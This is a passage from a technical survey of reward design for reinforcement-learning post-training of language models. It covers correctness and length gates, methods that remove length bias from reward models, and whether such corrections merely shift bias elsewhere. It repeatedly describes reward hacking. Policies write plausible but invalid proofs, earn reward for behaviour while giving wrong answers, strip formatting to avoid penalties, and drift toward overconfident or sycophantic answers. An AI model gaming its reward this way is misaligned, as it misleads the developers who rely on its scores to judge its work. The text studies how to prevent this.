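*H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) compares a hard gate, a soft gate and no gate on mathematics problems, most of which ask for a proof. A language model judges whether the proof is correct and rates its reasoning, p, from 1 to 5. Under the hard gate, a correct proof earns 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4), and an incorrect one earns nothing, whatever its rating. The soft gate lets incorrect proofs keep some reward. With no gate, the reward is a weighted sum of correctness and reasoning.

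| Rule | Problems solved (%) | Incorrect answers with a reasoning score of 3 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65 | 0.0 |
| Soft gate | 41.30 | 18.7 |
| No gate | 39.13 | 34.2 |

This ranking makes sense, because without a hard gate a policy can earn reward by copying the claim it is supposed to prove and adding plausible but invalid steps. But the test has only 46 problems, so the soft gate's deficit of 4.35 points is two problems, and the 6.52-point deficit without a gate is three. The hard gate's results also varied by two problems between training runs. Keeping the hard gate but changing the constants 0.6 and 4 in the formula gave accuracies from 39.4% to 42.8%, so those settings mattered about as much as the gate did.

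*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) offers some support from another domain, in which a language model learns to write reusable solver programs. It compared a hard gate, which requires a solution to satisfy all the constraints, with a rule that subtracts 0.15 for each violation. The paper calls this rule a soft gate, but it is a penalty. Over three training runs, the penalty led to an average pass rate of 57.4%, lower than the hard gate's, and most failures were still constraint violations. A high-scoring solution with one violation loses only 0.15, so it can easily outscore a mediocre solution that breaks no constraint.

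Hard gates seem to work less well when the check is a cut-off on a continuous score. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies an answer's quality reward by a length factor, so a poor answer gains little from being short. When quality is scored only as right or wrong, multiplying is equivalent to penalising length only in correct answers. In the paper's tests with continuous reward-model scores, versions that applied the length penalty only above a fixed quality threshold did worse than multiplication and made answers too short.

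A soft gate also helped an agent that answers questions by searching for information. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, first trained the agent on a weighted sum of correctness and four measures of behaviour, such as how well the answer drew on the retrieved text. The agent could therefore earn credit for its behaviour even when its answers were wrong. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

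Verma then multiplied the behaviour terms by F1 × σ(F1), where F1 measures how much the answer overlaps with the reference and σ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 when there is no overlap, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Verma reports that this stopped the exploitation and that a version without the gate did worse. The experiments on the reward's structure didn't include a hard gate.

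Verma chose a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. This shouldn't matter, since the training algorithm uses only the reward's value and never differentiates it. A better reason is that a nearly correct answer still earns some credit for good behaviour. However, three of the four behaviour terms are penalties for things like repeated searches, and the gate shrinks these too, so a completely wrong answer receives no penalty for wasteful searching.

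### A veto in image generation

The best test of a one-sided veto comes from image generation. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev partly on a preference reward learned from human votes. The trained model sometimes added garbled text, or produced photographic images when the prompt asked for another style. Ban and colleagues built detectors for both faults and compared adding the detectors' verdicts to the reward with using them to veto positive preference reward.

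The table shows how often Gemini preferred the trained model's images to the original model's. The two columns use different preference models, one trained on about five million votes and the other an existing public model.

| Use of the detectors | Arena preference model (%) | PickScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 58.1 |
| Added to the reward | 52.6 | 41.9 |
| One-sided veto | 63.5 | 57.1 |

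The veto did much better than the added term, but no better than having no detectors. Ban and colleagues argue that adding the verdicts to the reward lets the policy earn reward just by satisfying the detectors. A veto doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because when one image loses its reward, the group's average falls and every other image gains relative to that average. Each version was trained only once, though a second judge, GPT-5.4, also preferred the veto to the added term.

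### How length gates go wrong

Some training methods use correctness as the gate, so length affects the reward only for correct answers. The policy then can't gain by giving short wrong answers, but it may still learn to avoid good long ones. Vollmer (2026) reports this problem in *Think Twice* for Metis-1.6, a pair of small language models released in October 2026.

Vollmer's length reward gave 1 to a correct answer no longer than the median correct answer in its group, 1 − λ to a longer correct answer, and 0 to an incorrect one. Let p be the share of answers that are correct and s the share of correct answers that count as short. The group's average reward is then

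average = p × [s + (1 − s)(1 − λ)] = p × [1 − λ(1 − s)]

Training discourages a long correct answer when its reward, 1 − λ, is below this average, which happens when

p > (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − s))

With λ = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 / 0.75, or 2/3. Once more than two-thirds of the answers are correct, every long correct answer earns less than the average reward. For example, in a group of 16 with 8 correct answers, the average reward is 0.375 and a long correct answer earns 0.5, so training encourages it. With 12 correct answers, the average is 0.5625, so training discourages the same answer.

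When Vollmer trained the larger Metis model this way on mathematics and science, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 35.9% to 43.9% in 40 steps. By step 78 accuracy had fallen to 34.3%, and the median answer had shrunk from 1,122 tokens to 676. By then the average pass rate had risen above 56.7%, and the easier groups were past the two-thirds threshold.

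When a correct answer has a negative advantage, meaning its reward is below the group average, Vollmer's remedy is to set the advantage to zero. Vollmer used this in other training runs but never repeated the run that had declined, so neither the explanation nor the remedy has been tested directly.

A policy's probabilities must add up to one, so if the average reward is above 1 − λ, the policy can raise it further by moving probability away from long correct answers, which earn only 1 − λ. Any fixed discount for long correct answers will have this effect once accuracy is high enough, unless something blocks the downward push. Subtracting the group average is therefore not the underlying cause.

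*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) avoids the problem in open-ended writing by calculating each answer's advantage from quality alone. It then adds a bonus to shorter answers with a positive advantage, so length never makes a positive advantage negative. But if the reward model overrates padding, a padded answer can still have a positive advantage.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) compares lengths only among correct answers and multiplies the length term by the share of answers that are correct. This protects answers to hard prompts, where few are correct, from the pressure to be brief. That pressure is still strongest on easy prompts, where Metis-1.6 had trouble.

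Penalising length in wrong answers creates a different problem. GRPO usually divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. If a group consists of two wrong answers, 500 and 501 tokens long, this turns a tiny difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1. The update is as strong as it would be for one right answer and one wrong one. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) argues for applying length terms only to correct answers for this reason. In its proof, the advantages grow without limit as the two lengths converge, but with only two answers they actually stay at +1 and −1.

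#### When an empty answer wins

A reward that discourages short answers can also backfire. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, trained a model to transcribe document pages, a task where a reference transcription provides a target length. Their soft gate multiplies the content scores by a factor that depends on the output's length relative to the reference. With a small allowance for short pages, the factor is:

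- 1 between 0.6 and 1.5 times the reference length
- falling steadily above 1.5 times, to 0 at 4 times
- falling steadily below 0.6 times, to a minimum of 0.3 at 0.2 times

Overlong outputs also get a penalty, but short ones don't, because a penalty for shortness could give an empty output a higher reward than half a page. Suppose half a page earns 0.4 for its content and loses 0.5 for being short, for a total of −0.1. If the scoring program gives an empty output 0 because there is nothing to check, the empty output scores higher. The soft gate would instead multiply the 0.4 by about 0.83, so half a page would still earn 0.33.

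Rangapur and colleagues found related faults by testing each part of the reward on constructed answers. When parts with nothing to compare returned a middle score, an empty answer received a quarter of the total. The researchers also realised that penalising only unfinished tables would lower the score more for an incomplete table than for a missing one.

A penalty's influence also depends on how the training algorithm rescales it. In one run, Rangapur and colleagues standardised each part of the reward separately, which gave rarely triggered penalties as much influence as the scores they were meant to protect. The policy learned to avoid the formatting penalty by removing formatting, and its formatting score collapsed.

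### When a hard gate is justified

A hard gate makes sense if the requirement is explicit, the check is accurate, failure outweighs any quality the answer has, and enough answers pass for the model being trained to learn from them. The bread prompt meets the first condition because it states a 30-word limit. If a prompt states no limit, a developer has to invent one to use a length gate, and the gate will reject answers for breaking a rule the user never set.

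The image experiments support applying checks selectively. Ban and colleagues rewarded images for avoiding unrequested additions, either on every prompt or only on prompts that called for strict adherence. Restricting the check to strict prompts raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2% with one preference model and from 52.0% to 58.1% with the other. But a language model decided which prompts were strict, and it agreed with human labels on 89.5% of 400 prompts, so choosing where to apply the check also introduces errors.

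The second condition, an accurate check, is easier to meet for a word limit than for relevance, which usually needs a judge. Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their robot experiments. Across 75 tasks, they got 58.8% success with fixed rules that could read the simulator's exact state and 49.0% with a vision-language model as the gate. On tasks with fluids, where it is hard to write a rule for when a step is complete, the model did better, with 51.9% success against 39.5% for the rules. For text, this suggests using a program to count where possible and a judge for relevance, perhaps with a softer rule so that each mistake has less effect.

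An answer that fails an explicit requirement may not deserve a zero, even if the check is perfect. If a website cuts off text after 30 words, a longer answer may be useless there. But a person reading the bread answers would probably prefer an excellent 31-word explanation to a poor 30-word one. A hard gate rejects the 31-word answer just as it rejects a 300-word one. A soft gate that gradually lowers the score as the answer gets longer would fit that reader's preferences better. Breaking a constraint is usually more serious in a solver program, which may be why the hard gate did well there.

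The last condition, that enough answers pass, depends on the policy as well as the prompt, so it is easy to overlook. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing, a group of 16 will contain no passing answer 44% of the time. If the chance is 1%, that rises to 85%. Under a hard gate, every answer in such a group gets zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. If exactly one answer passes with a positive score, standard GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.9 whether its quality score is 0.1 or 0.9.

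Errors in the check make this worse. If only 1% of answers comply and the gate has the same error rates as before, 91% of the answers that pass will not comply. Early training would then mostly reinforce answers that the gate passed by mistake.

Verma recommends giving partial credit, fine-tuning the policy on good examples first, or starting with easier tasks. A large fixed penalty wouldn't help the policy learn to comply when every answer fails, because it lowers all the scores equally. Training would still favour better-written answers, but not those closer to the limit. A soft gate that depends on the distance from the limit would favour the closer answers. If every answer to the bread prompt were too long, a 40-word answer would score higher than an equally good 80-word one, and the policy could gradually learn to shorten its answers to 30 words.

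## Taking length out of the score

A length gate works only when the prompt sets a limit, so developers also try to remove the effect of length from the score itself. This correction can be applied to any prompt, but most versions ignore what the prompt asks for. They would treat the padded 54-word bread answer the same way under a 30-word limit as under a 300-word one, so they can't enforce either limit.

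Developers can correct for length after scoring, while training the reward model, by editing the finished reward model, or while training the policy. The difficulty in each case is to stop rewarding padding while still rewarding useful detail.

### Subtracting the trend after scoring

The cheapest corrections need only a batch of answers with their scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of the answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length:

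r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + bonus(length of y)

One method estimates the length bonus from the average score of answers of similar length, then subtracts it. Suppose answers of about 100 words average 1.0 and answers of about 300 words average 2.0. A 100-word answer that scored 1.5 drops to 0.5, and a 300-word answer that scored 2.1 drops to 0.1, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

A simple average depends on how close two lengths must be to count as similar. The main version of the method therefore uses locally weighted regression:

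1. For each answer, take a fixed share of the batch, choosing the answers closest to it in length.
2. Fit a straight line of score against length through them, giving the closest answers the most weight.
3. Read off the line's value at the answer's own length.
4. Give less weight to answers whose scores lie far from the fitted trend, and repeat the fit a few times.
5. Subtract the final value from the answer's score.

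This takes about 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 answers. Across 33 reward models, it raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 2.93 points. The paper's headline figure of 3.11 comes from a version that applies a fixed length penalty first. A fixed penalty alone added a little over 2 points. However, the shorter answer is the right one in about 60% of RewardBench pairs, so the test favours any correction towards shorter answers. When Huang and colleagues subtracted 1.4 times the estimated bonus, which overcorrects for length, the gain was slightly larger, at 3.14 points.

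Their DPO results are better evidence. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered about 60,000 prompts, the reward model FsfairX labelled the answers, and the same Llama model then trained on those labels. Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.8% with the original scores, 50.0% with a fixed penalty and 51.4% with calibration. Its average answer was 2,404 characters long with the original scores and 1,867 with calibration, compared with 1,967 before training.

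A fixed length penalty did almost as well in that experiment, but its size has to suit the scale of the reward model's scores. With Eurus-RM-7B, the usual penalty was too small to matter. A measure of how much chatbots can change their win rates by writing shorter or longer answers stayed at 37.8% with the penalty, while calibration cut it to 11.8%.

The method assumes that average quality doesn't vary with length, so it can remove real differences in quality when that assumption is wrong. The earlier scorer that counts correct facts gave 2, 4 and 6 to answers of 100, 200 and 300 words. The trend line runs exactly through those scores, so calibration would reduce all three to zero and erase a good ranking. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, for example when every prompt asks for brevity. They offer a multiplier that adjusts how much of the bonus the method subtracts,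 but someone has to choose its value for each set of prompts.

Shinoda and colleagues applied the same calibration to FsfairX on RM-Bench, where the correct answer has more detail and formatting than the wrong one in easy comparisons and less in hard comparisons.

| FsfairX scores | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
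| Calibrated | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

Calibration reversed the model's preference but did not change its overall accuracy. Pooling the prompts may partly explain this. The trend comes from all prompts together, so it includes the arbitrary offsets between them. Subtracting it can therefore change the order of two answers to the same prompt for no good reason.

### Training the reward model to ignore length

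Later work usually compares itself with ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. ODIN gives the reward model two output layers that read the same internal state. Training fits the sum of the two outputs to the labels while pushing one output's correlation with length up and the other's towards zero. Developers then discard the length output and use only the other. (ALBM keeps the length output and lets the prompt set its weight.)

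Even when score and length have zero correlation, a policy may still be able to raise its score by writing longer answers. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 words score 1, 2 and 1, the correlation is zero, but a policy that writes 100-word answers can gain a point by doubling their length.

#### Fitting the shape of the bias

Real reward models can have a curve of this kind. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that scores rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per word would be too small for short answers and too large for long ones.

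Their method, FiMi-RM, begins by training an ordinary reward model and letting it acquire the bias. A small network that sees only an answer's length then learns to predict the reward model's score. In the last stage, training alternates every eight steps between this network and the reward model, whose loss becomes

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + |correlation(score, score predicted from length)|

Because the prediction can follow a curve, the second term penalises patterns that a plain correlation with length would miss.

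Zhao and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 of Anthropic's dialogue pairs. The first three columns below show agreement with labellers. The last two show the length-controlled win rate and average length of the answers picked by best-of-8 sampling.

| Reward model | All pairs (%) | Chosen answer longer (%) | Chosen answer shorter (%) | Win rate (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
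| Ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 68.3 | 148 |
| Fixed length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 144 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 71.4 | 115 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 72.6 | 125 |

FiMi-RM's agreement with labellers fell seven points where they chose the longer answer and rose nine where they chose the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues interpret the fall as the removal of a shortcut, and the better win rate supports that interpretation. They also concede that people often rightly prefer a thorough answer. Their network learns one curve for all prompts, so it doesn't distinguish a request for an essay from a request for a date. In some of the cases where agreement was lost, the longer answer may have been better.

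#### Changing the training pairs

In ordinary data, content and length vary together. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, made pairs that vary one at a time. They sampled 50,000 pairs from RLHFlow in which the preferred answer was clearly the longer. Call the longer answer L and the shorter one S:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites L at the length of S, keeping the meaning. It also lengthens S to match L.
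2. A reference reward model scores the originals and the rewrites. If it preferred L to S but ranks S above most of the shortened versions of L, its first choice probably depended on length.
3. The new training data then label S as better than the shortened L.
4. Further pairs set L against a copy of the same length with worse content, such as missing details, and label L as better.

By this test, 47% of the pairs showed length bias, and they yielded about 412,000 training pairs.

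The correction removed the preference for length, but the corrected model was only about as accurate as guessing. On pairs where Chatbot Arena users had preferred a much shorter answer, the ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model was right 24.9% of the time and the corrected one 49.3%. On RewardBench, the scores were 48.6% and 50.6%. Guessing gives about 50% on both tests. Kim and colleagues also report a gain on RewardBench 2, from 25.0% to 27.6%, but the five domain scores they list for the ordinary model average 29.3%, not 25.0%, so accuracy there seems to have fallen.

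The policies did much better than those scores suggest. PPO with the corrected model gave a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% with the ordinary one, and its answers were 45% shorter. A reward model that performs near chance seems unlikely to nearly double a win rate unless it scores the policy's own answers far more accurately than those in the tests.

Two features of the data may explain the weak scores. The reference model labels the rewritten pairs, so the labels are only as good as its judgement of content. Both answers in every new pair are also about the same length, so the reward model is never trained on a case where the extra length made an answer better.

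#### Keeping the answer and changing the prompt

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, turn the usual comparison around. Each new training example contains one answer and two prompts:

- A chosen answer must score higher under the original prompt than under the same prompt with a length limit that the answer breaks.
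- A rejected answer must score higher under a prompt with a length limit that it meets than under the original prompt.

If the padded bread answer were a chosen answer, it would have to score higher under "Explain why bread dough rises" than under the same prompt with a 30-word limit. A length bonus adds the same amount to both scores and so can't create that difference. The model can fit these examples only if its score depends on the limit.

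Adding these examples to the ordinary training pairs improved accuracy. For the test, GPT-4o rewrote each pair twice, making the better answer longer in one version and shorter in the other. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose the better answer 55.6% of the time with ordinary training, 60.9% with ODIN and 72.4% with the added examples. Leaving out either kind of added example lowered accuracy to 58.5% or less. In PPO, a policy trained with another reward model that had learned from the added examples gave answers less than half as long as a policy trained with the ordinary reward model, and its answers won 49.3% of quality comparisons instead of 40.3%.

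Because of the same cancellation, the new examples don't force the model to drop its length bonus on prompts without a limit. Cai and colleagues suggest that once a model has learned to recognise length explicitly, length no longer influences its scores unintentionally. Their results fit this idea, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

Unlike the other methods in this section, this one resembles a gate, because it trains the reward model to respect stated length limits. Length therefore still counts, as it should, when the prompt mentions it. Ordinary reward models picked the answer that met a limit close to 50% of the time. Simply adding limits to the prompts of ordinary training pairs improved that figure but made the models worse at judging quality. Even with this method, meeting a limit is only part of the score, so a good enough 54-word answer could still beat one that kept to "at most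 30 words", which a hard gate wouldn't allow.

#### Hiding which answer is longer

Li and colleagues set a stricter standard than zero correlation, namely that the reward model's internal state shouldn't reveal which of two answers is longer. During training, a small classifier looks at the difference between the model's internal states for the chosen and rejected answers and guesses whether the chosen one is longer. The reward model's loss includes a penalty for letting it succeed:

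penalty = average over i of [log q(b_i | h_i) − average over j of log q(b_j | h_i)]

For pair i, h_i is the difference in internal states, b_i records whether the chosen answer is longer, and q is the classifier's probability. The second term uses labels from the whole batch, so the penalty is near zero when the internal states carry no information about relative length. Training alternates between the classifier and the reward model.

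Li and colleagues used 80,000 pairs from Skywork's collection, in which the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). An ordinary reward model trained on these pairs still had a correlation of 0.533 between score and length on RM-Bench. The new method lowered it to 0.468, the lowest of the methods they compared, but the change is small, with length accounting for 22% of the variation in scores instead of 28%. The classifier compares only answers to the same prompt, while the correlation pools all prompts, so much of what remains may come from differences between prompts, which the method does not address.

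PPO with this reward model gave answers averaging 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline, and the average score over nine general tests rose from 62.8% to 66.2%. One trivia test accounted for more than three-quarters of that gain. The penalty applies to every pair, including those where the longer answer was better because it contained more, so a strong penalty could suppress useful signals along with the bias.

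### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model for each newly found bias is expensive, so some methods change the finished model. Fein and colleagues remove the direction in its internal state that separates wordy solutions from concise ones. If h is the internal state and p a direction of length 1, the edited state is

h_new = h − (p · h) p

Suppose the state consisted of the two numbers 3 and 4, and the model's output layer multiplied them by 1 and 0.5 and added the results to get a score of 5. If the second number represented wordiness, the edit would set it to zero, lowering the score to 3.

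The table uses the test with correct solutions to school mathematics problems at ordinary and expanded length. It shows how much accuracy changes when the correct solution is the expanded one, so an unbiased model would show no change.

| Reward model | Change before the edit (points) | Change after the edit (points) | Accuracy with expanded solutions after the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 46.6 |
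| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 75.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 69.8 |

The edit helps whether a model overrates or underrates long solutions, because it removes the direction's influence in both cases. Once length no longer affected its score, DeBERTa no longer did better than guessing. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant.

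The edit was less reliable outside mathematics. On RewardBench 2, AllenAI-Llama-8B's pooled correlation between score and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues think this reversed an earlier overcorrection, but a developer who wanted scores unrelated to length would consider it a failure. Average accuracy on that test fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The edit worked better for picking the best of 64 answers to AlpacaEval's instructions. It reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and did better than the calibration of Huang and colleagues. But Fein and colleagues built a new direction from AlpacaEval answers for that experiment, so a developer may need a separate direction for each kind of task. The wordy solutions that define the mathematics direction also explain each step more fully, so removing that direction may remove some credit for explanation.

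#### Fixing individual neurons

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with an answer's length or with one of four other features, such as bold text and exclamation marks. Whenever the model scores an answer, they replace each of these neurons' activity with that neuron's median. The edit changed about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons, and most of the neurons they identified were in the early layers.

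The method avoids the reversal that calibration caused, mainly because it changes so little. FsfairX's accuracy on pairs with a shorter preferred answer went from 77.9% to 78.0%, and its accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. After DPO on the edited model's labels, Llama's answers averaged 2,345 characters, compared with 2,368 with the unedited model's labels. Llama's ordinary AlpacaEval win rate rose from 49.7% to 51.2%, so the edit may be useful, but it does little to reduce length bias. A neuron that responds to length may also respond to how much an answer says, and a stronger edit would risk removing both signals.

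#### Editing the output layer

*HARVE* leaves the internal state alone and edits the output layer, the list of weights w that turns the state into a score. It starts from pairs in which the reward model wrongly preferred the faulty answer. For each of the three or four kinds of professional error that a model handles worst, it averages the difference between the internal states of the faulty and good answers, which gives one direction per kind. The edit is

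w_new = w − α × (the part of w that lies along those directions)

When α = 1, there is a single direction, and the output layer only multiplies and adds, this gives the same scores as subtracting that direction from the internal state. The main difference from the edit by Fein and colleagues is therefore the choice of directions. HARVE's directions come from legal and policy answers of nearly equal length, so they contain little information about length.

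The table shows the effect on off-topic pairs and on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons, neither of which supplied any directions.

| Reward model | α | Off-topic pairs, before and after (%) | Hard chat, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 2.50 | 47.4, 65.5 | 16.5, 53.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 1.25 | 52.2, 69.0 | 26.4, 49.9 |
| FsfairX-8B | 1.75 | 53.5, 62.4 | 20.7, 31.3 |
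| InternLM2-1.8B | 1.10 | 52.2, 55.3 | 24.3, 19.9 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 88.9, 90.3 | 31.8, 64.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 81.4, 82.7 | 55.0, 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1.10 | 92.0, 91.2 | 32.6, 50.9 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1.60 | 66.8, 63.7 | 29.2, 35.4 |

Off-topic accuracy rose by as much as 18 points, but fell for two models, by two and seven pairs out of 226. Models that had been near chance gained the most. Surprisingly, faults in legal answers helped with off-topic chat, which suggests that the directions capture something general, perhaps a tendency to reward confident, polished text.

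Every α in the table is above 1, so the edit reverses a preference rather than just removing it. At α = 2.5, a feature that used to add one point now subtracts one and a half. This may explain part of the improvement on the hard comparisons, where penalising polish or detail is enough to pick the right answer. *HARVE* doesn't report results on the easy comparisons, which would show whether the edited models now underrate good detailed answers.

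### Rescaling rewards while the policy trains

The last place to correct length bias is the policy's training, where the algorithm compensates for the bias that remains in the reward model. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes group relative reward rescaling, which multiplies an answer's quality score by a factor that falls as the answer gets longer relative to others in its group.

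Suppose the score is the quality reward multiplied by 1 / (1 + 0.5 × length / average length in the group), and a group contains two answers, of 100 and 300 tokens. The factors are 0.80 and 0.57. If both answers have a quality reward of 0.9, the shorter one scores 0.21 higher. If both have a reward of 0.1, it scores only 0.02 higher. A fixed penalty per token would give the shorter answer the same advantage in both cases.

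In the March 2026 results, standard GRPO doubled the average answer length from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, while GRPO with rescaling left it almost unchanged at 1,178. The extra tokens weren't necessarily useless, since a policy that has learned to solve harder problems may need more room. But even if its length is justified, the longer answer in the example must earn 1.4 times the quality reward of the shorter one to break even.

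Comparing lengths within a group avoids penalising long answers when the prompt calls for them, because the other answers in the group are long too. But it doesn't enforce a stated length. If a prompt asks for at least 1,000 words and two otherwise equal answers have 800 and 1,200, the factor gives the 800-word answer the higher score, even though it breaks the request. A developer could first apply a word-count gate to enforce the minimum, then discourage padding by rescaling only the scores of answers that pass.

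## Whether a correction removes the bias or moves it

A length correction can shorten a policy's answers without improving them, because the policy may start to exploit another feature that the reward model overrates. *Reward Bias Substitution*, first released in May 2026, argues that this happens and that the usual tests of a correction can't detect it.

### Why correcting length can change other features

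Reward models give credit for several features, which are often correlated. Language models sometimes hedge and elaborate when they are unsure, so their longer answers can be the less confident ones. Reward models also tend to reward confidence. Leng and colleagues raised an answer's score just by attaching a higher stated confidence to it. Under a length penalty, a policy that drops its caveats therefore reduces its penalty and also gains any reward for sounding sure.

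The researchers looked for a similar link between length and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They used 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. The models' separate verdicts on who was at fault were not reliably linked to length, so this result depends on how one measures sycophancy.

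Suppose a reward model's score is

r = a × length + b × confidence + c × accuracy

A simple correction subtracts the length term:

r′ = r − a × length

The developer estimates a, the credit for length, on the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and answers used to test the reward model. On that set, subtracting the length term removes this credit and leaves b, the credit for confidence, unchanged. The correction passes a test for length bias there almost automatically, because the estimate came from the same data.

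The answers a policy produces after optimisation against the reward model (the policy-induced distribution) may be quite unlike the test answers, so the estimate of *a* may be wrong for them. If the length bonus levels off in longer answers, as Zhao and colleagues found, a value of *a* estimated from short answers would penalise long ones too heavily.

### Success, substitution and overcorrection

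A developer can find out what a correction did by training one policy on the original scores and another on the corrected scores, then comparing their answers. Let ΔJ be the change in the answers' true average quality and Δ_j the change in the average level of an unwanted feature j other than length, such as misplaced confidence.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes (every Δ_j = 0) | Another unwanted feature changes (some Δ_j ≠ 0) |
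|---|---|---|
| Rises (ΔJ > 0) | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same (ΔJ = 0) | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls (ΔJ < 0) | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection may mean that the correction was too large, or that length carried useful information which any correction would remove. A developer can check by training more policies with, say, a quarter or half of the correction. If one of those beats the uncorrected policy, the full correction was too large.

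These labels are strict because any change in another unwanted feature counts as contamination, even a decrease. A correction that made answers shorter, less sycophantic and better would be labelled a "contaminated success", although most developers would consider it a success.

### What a fixed test set can't reveal

The paper proves that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the test set.

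The proof describes four cases with the same reward model, correction and test set. Only the starting policy differs. In terms of the example above, let a, b and c all equal 1, and suppose that only accuracy matters. If the features follow bell curves with a variance of 1, removing the length term changes the trained policy by

Δ_confidence = −Cov(length, confidence) / β

ΔJ = −Cov(length, accuracy) / β

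where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model, and the covariances are those in the starting policy's own answers.

| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, accuracy) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the starting policy's longer answers are also more accurate. The length bonus had been improving accuracy by accident, so removing it makes the answers less accurate. The test set comes from a different source and gives no information about these covariances.

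The harmful substitution in this table is odd because confidence falls along with length. If the covariance were −0.5, as one would expect when hedging makes answers longer, confidence would rise and the proof would work just as well. But the formulas don't quite fit the paper's description of optimisation pressure moving from one feature to another. The credit for confidence is the same before and after the correction. With the negative covariance, confidence would rise only because the correction removes a length bonus that had favoured hedged answers.

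The paper also proves that measuring ΔJ and every Δ_j on the answers of both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This is true almost by definition, since these quantities define the outcomes. Measuring ΔJ is the hard part, because a developer with an exact measure of true quality could train on it and wouldn't need a reward model.

The impossibility result doesn't rule out every ordinary test set, because it requires test answers that differ from the starting policy's own. If the test answers come from that policy and β is known, a tester can weight each one by e^(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely wrote.

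Test scores can also be informative without proving success. In experiments by Wen and colleagues that the paper cites, the rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy performance, as scored by other reward models, was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score gap, the reward model ranks all answers as before and its accuracy doesn't change, but the policy trains as though the KL coefficient β had doubled.

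### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. They took scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted a length penalty:

reward = score − λ × tokens / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each version with four random seeds. They tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. For each TriviaQA answer, the policy also output an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right.

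| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (%) | 71 | 72 | 71 | 65 |

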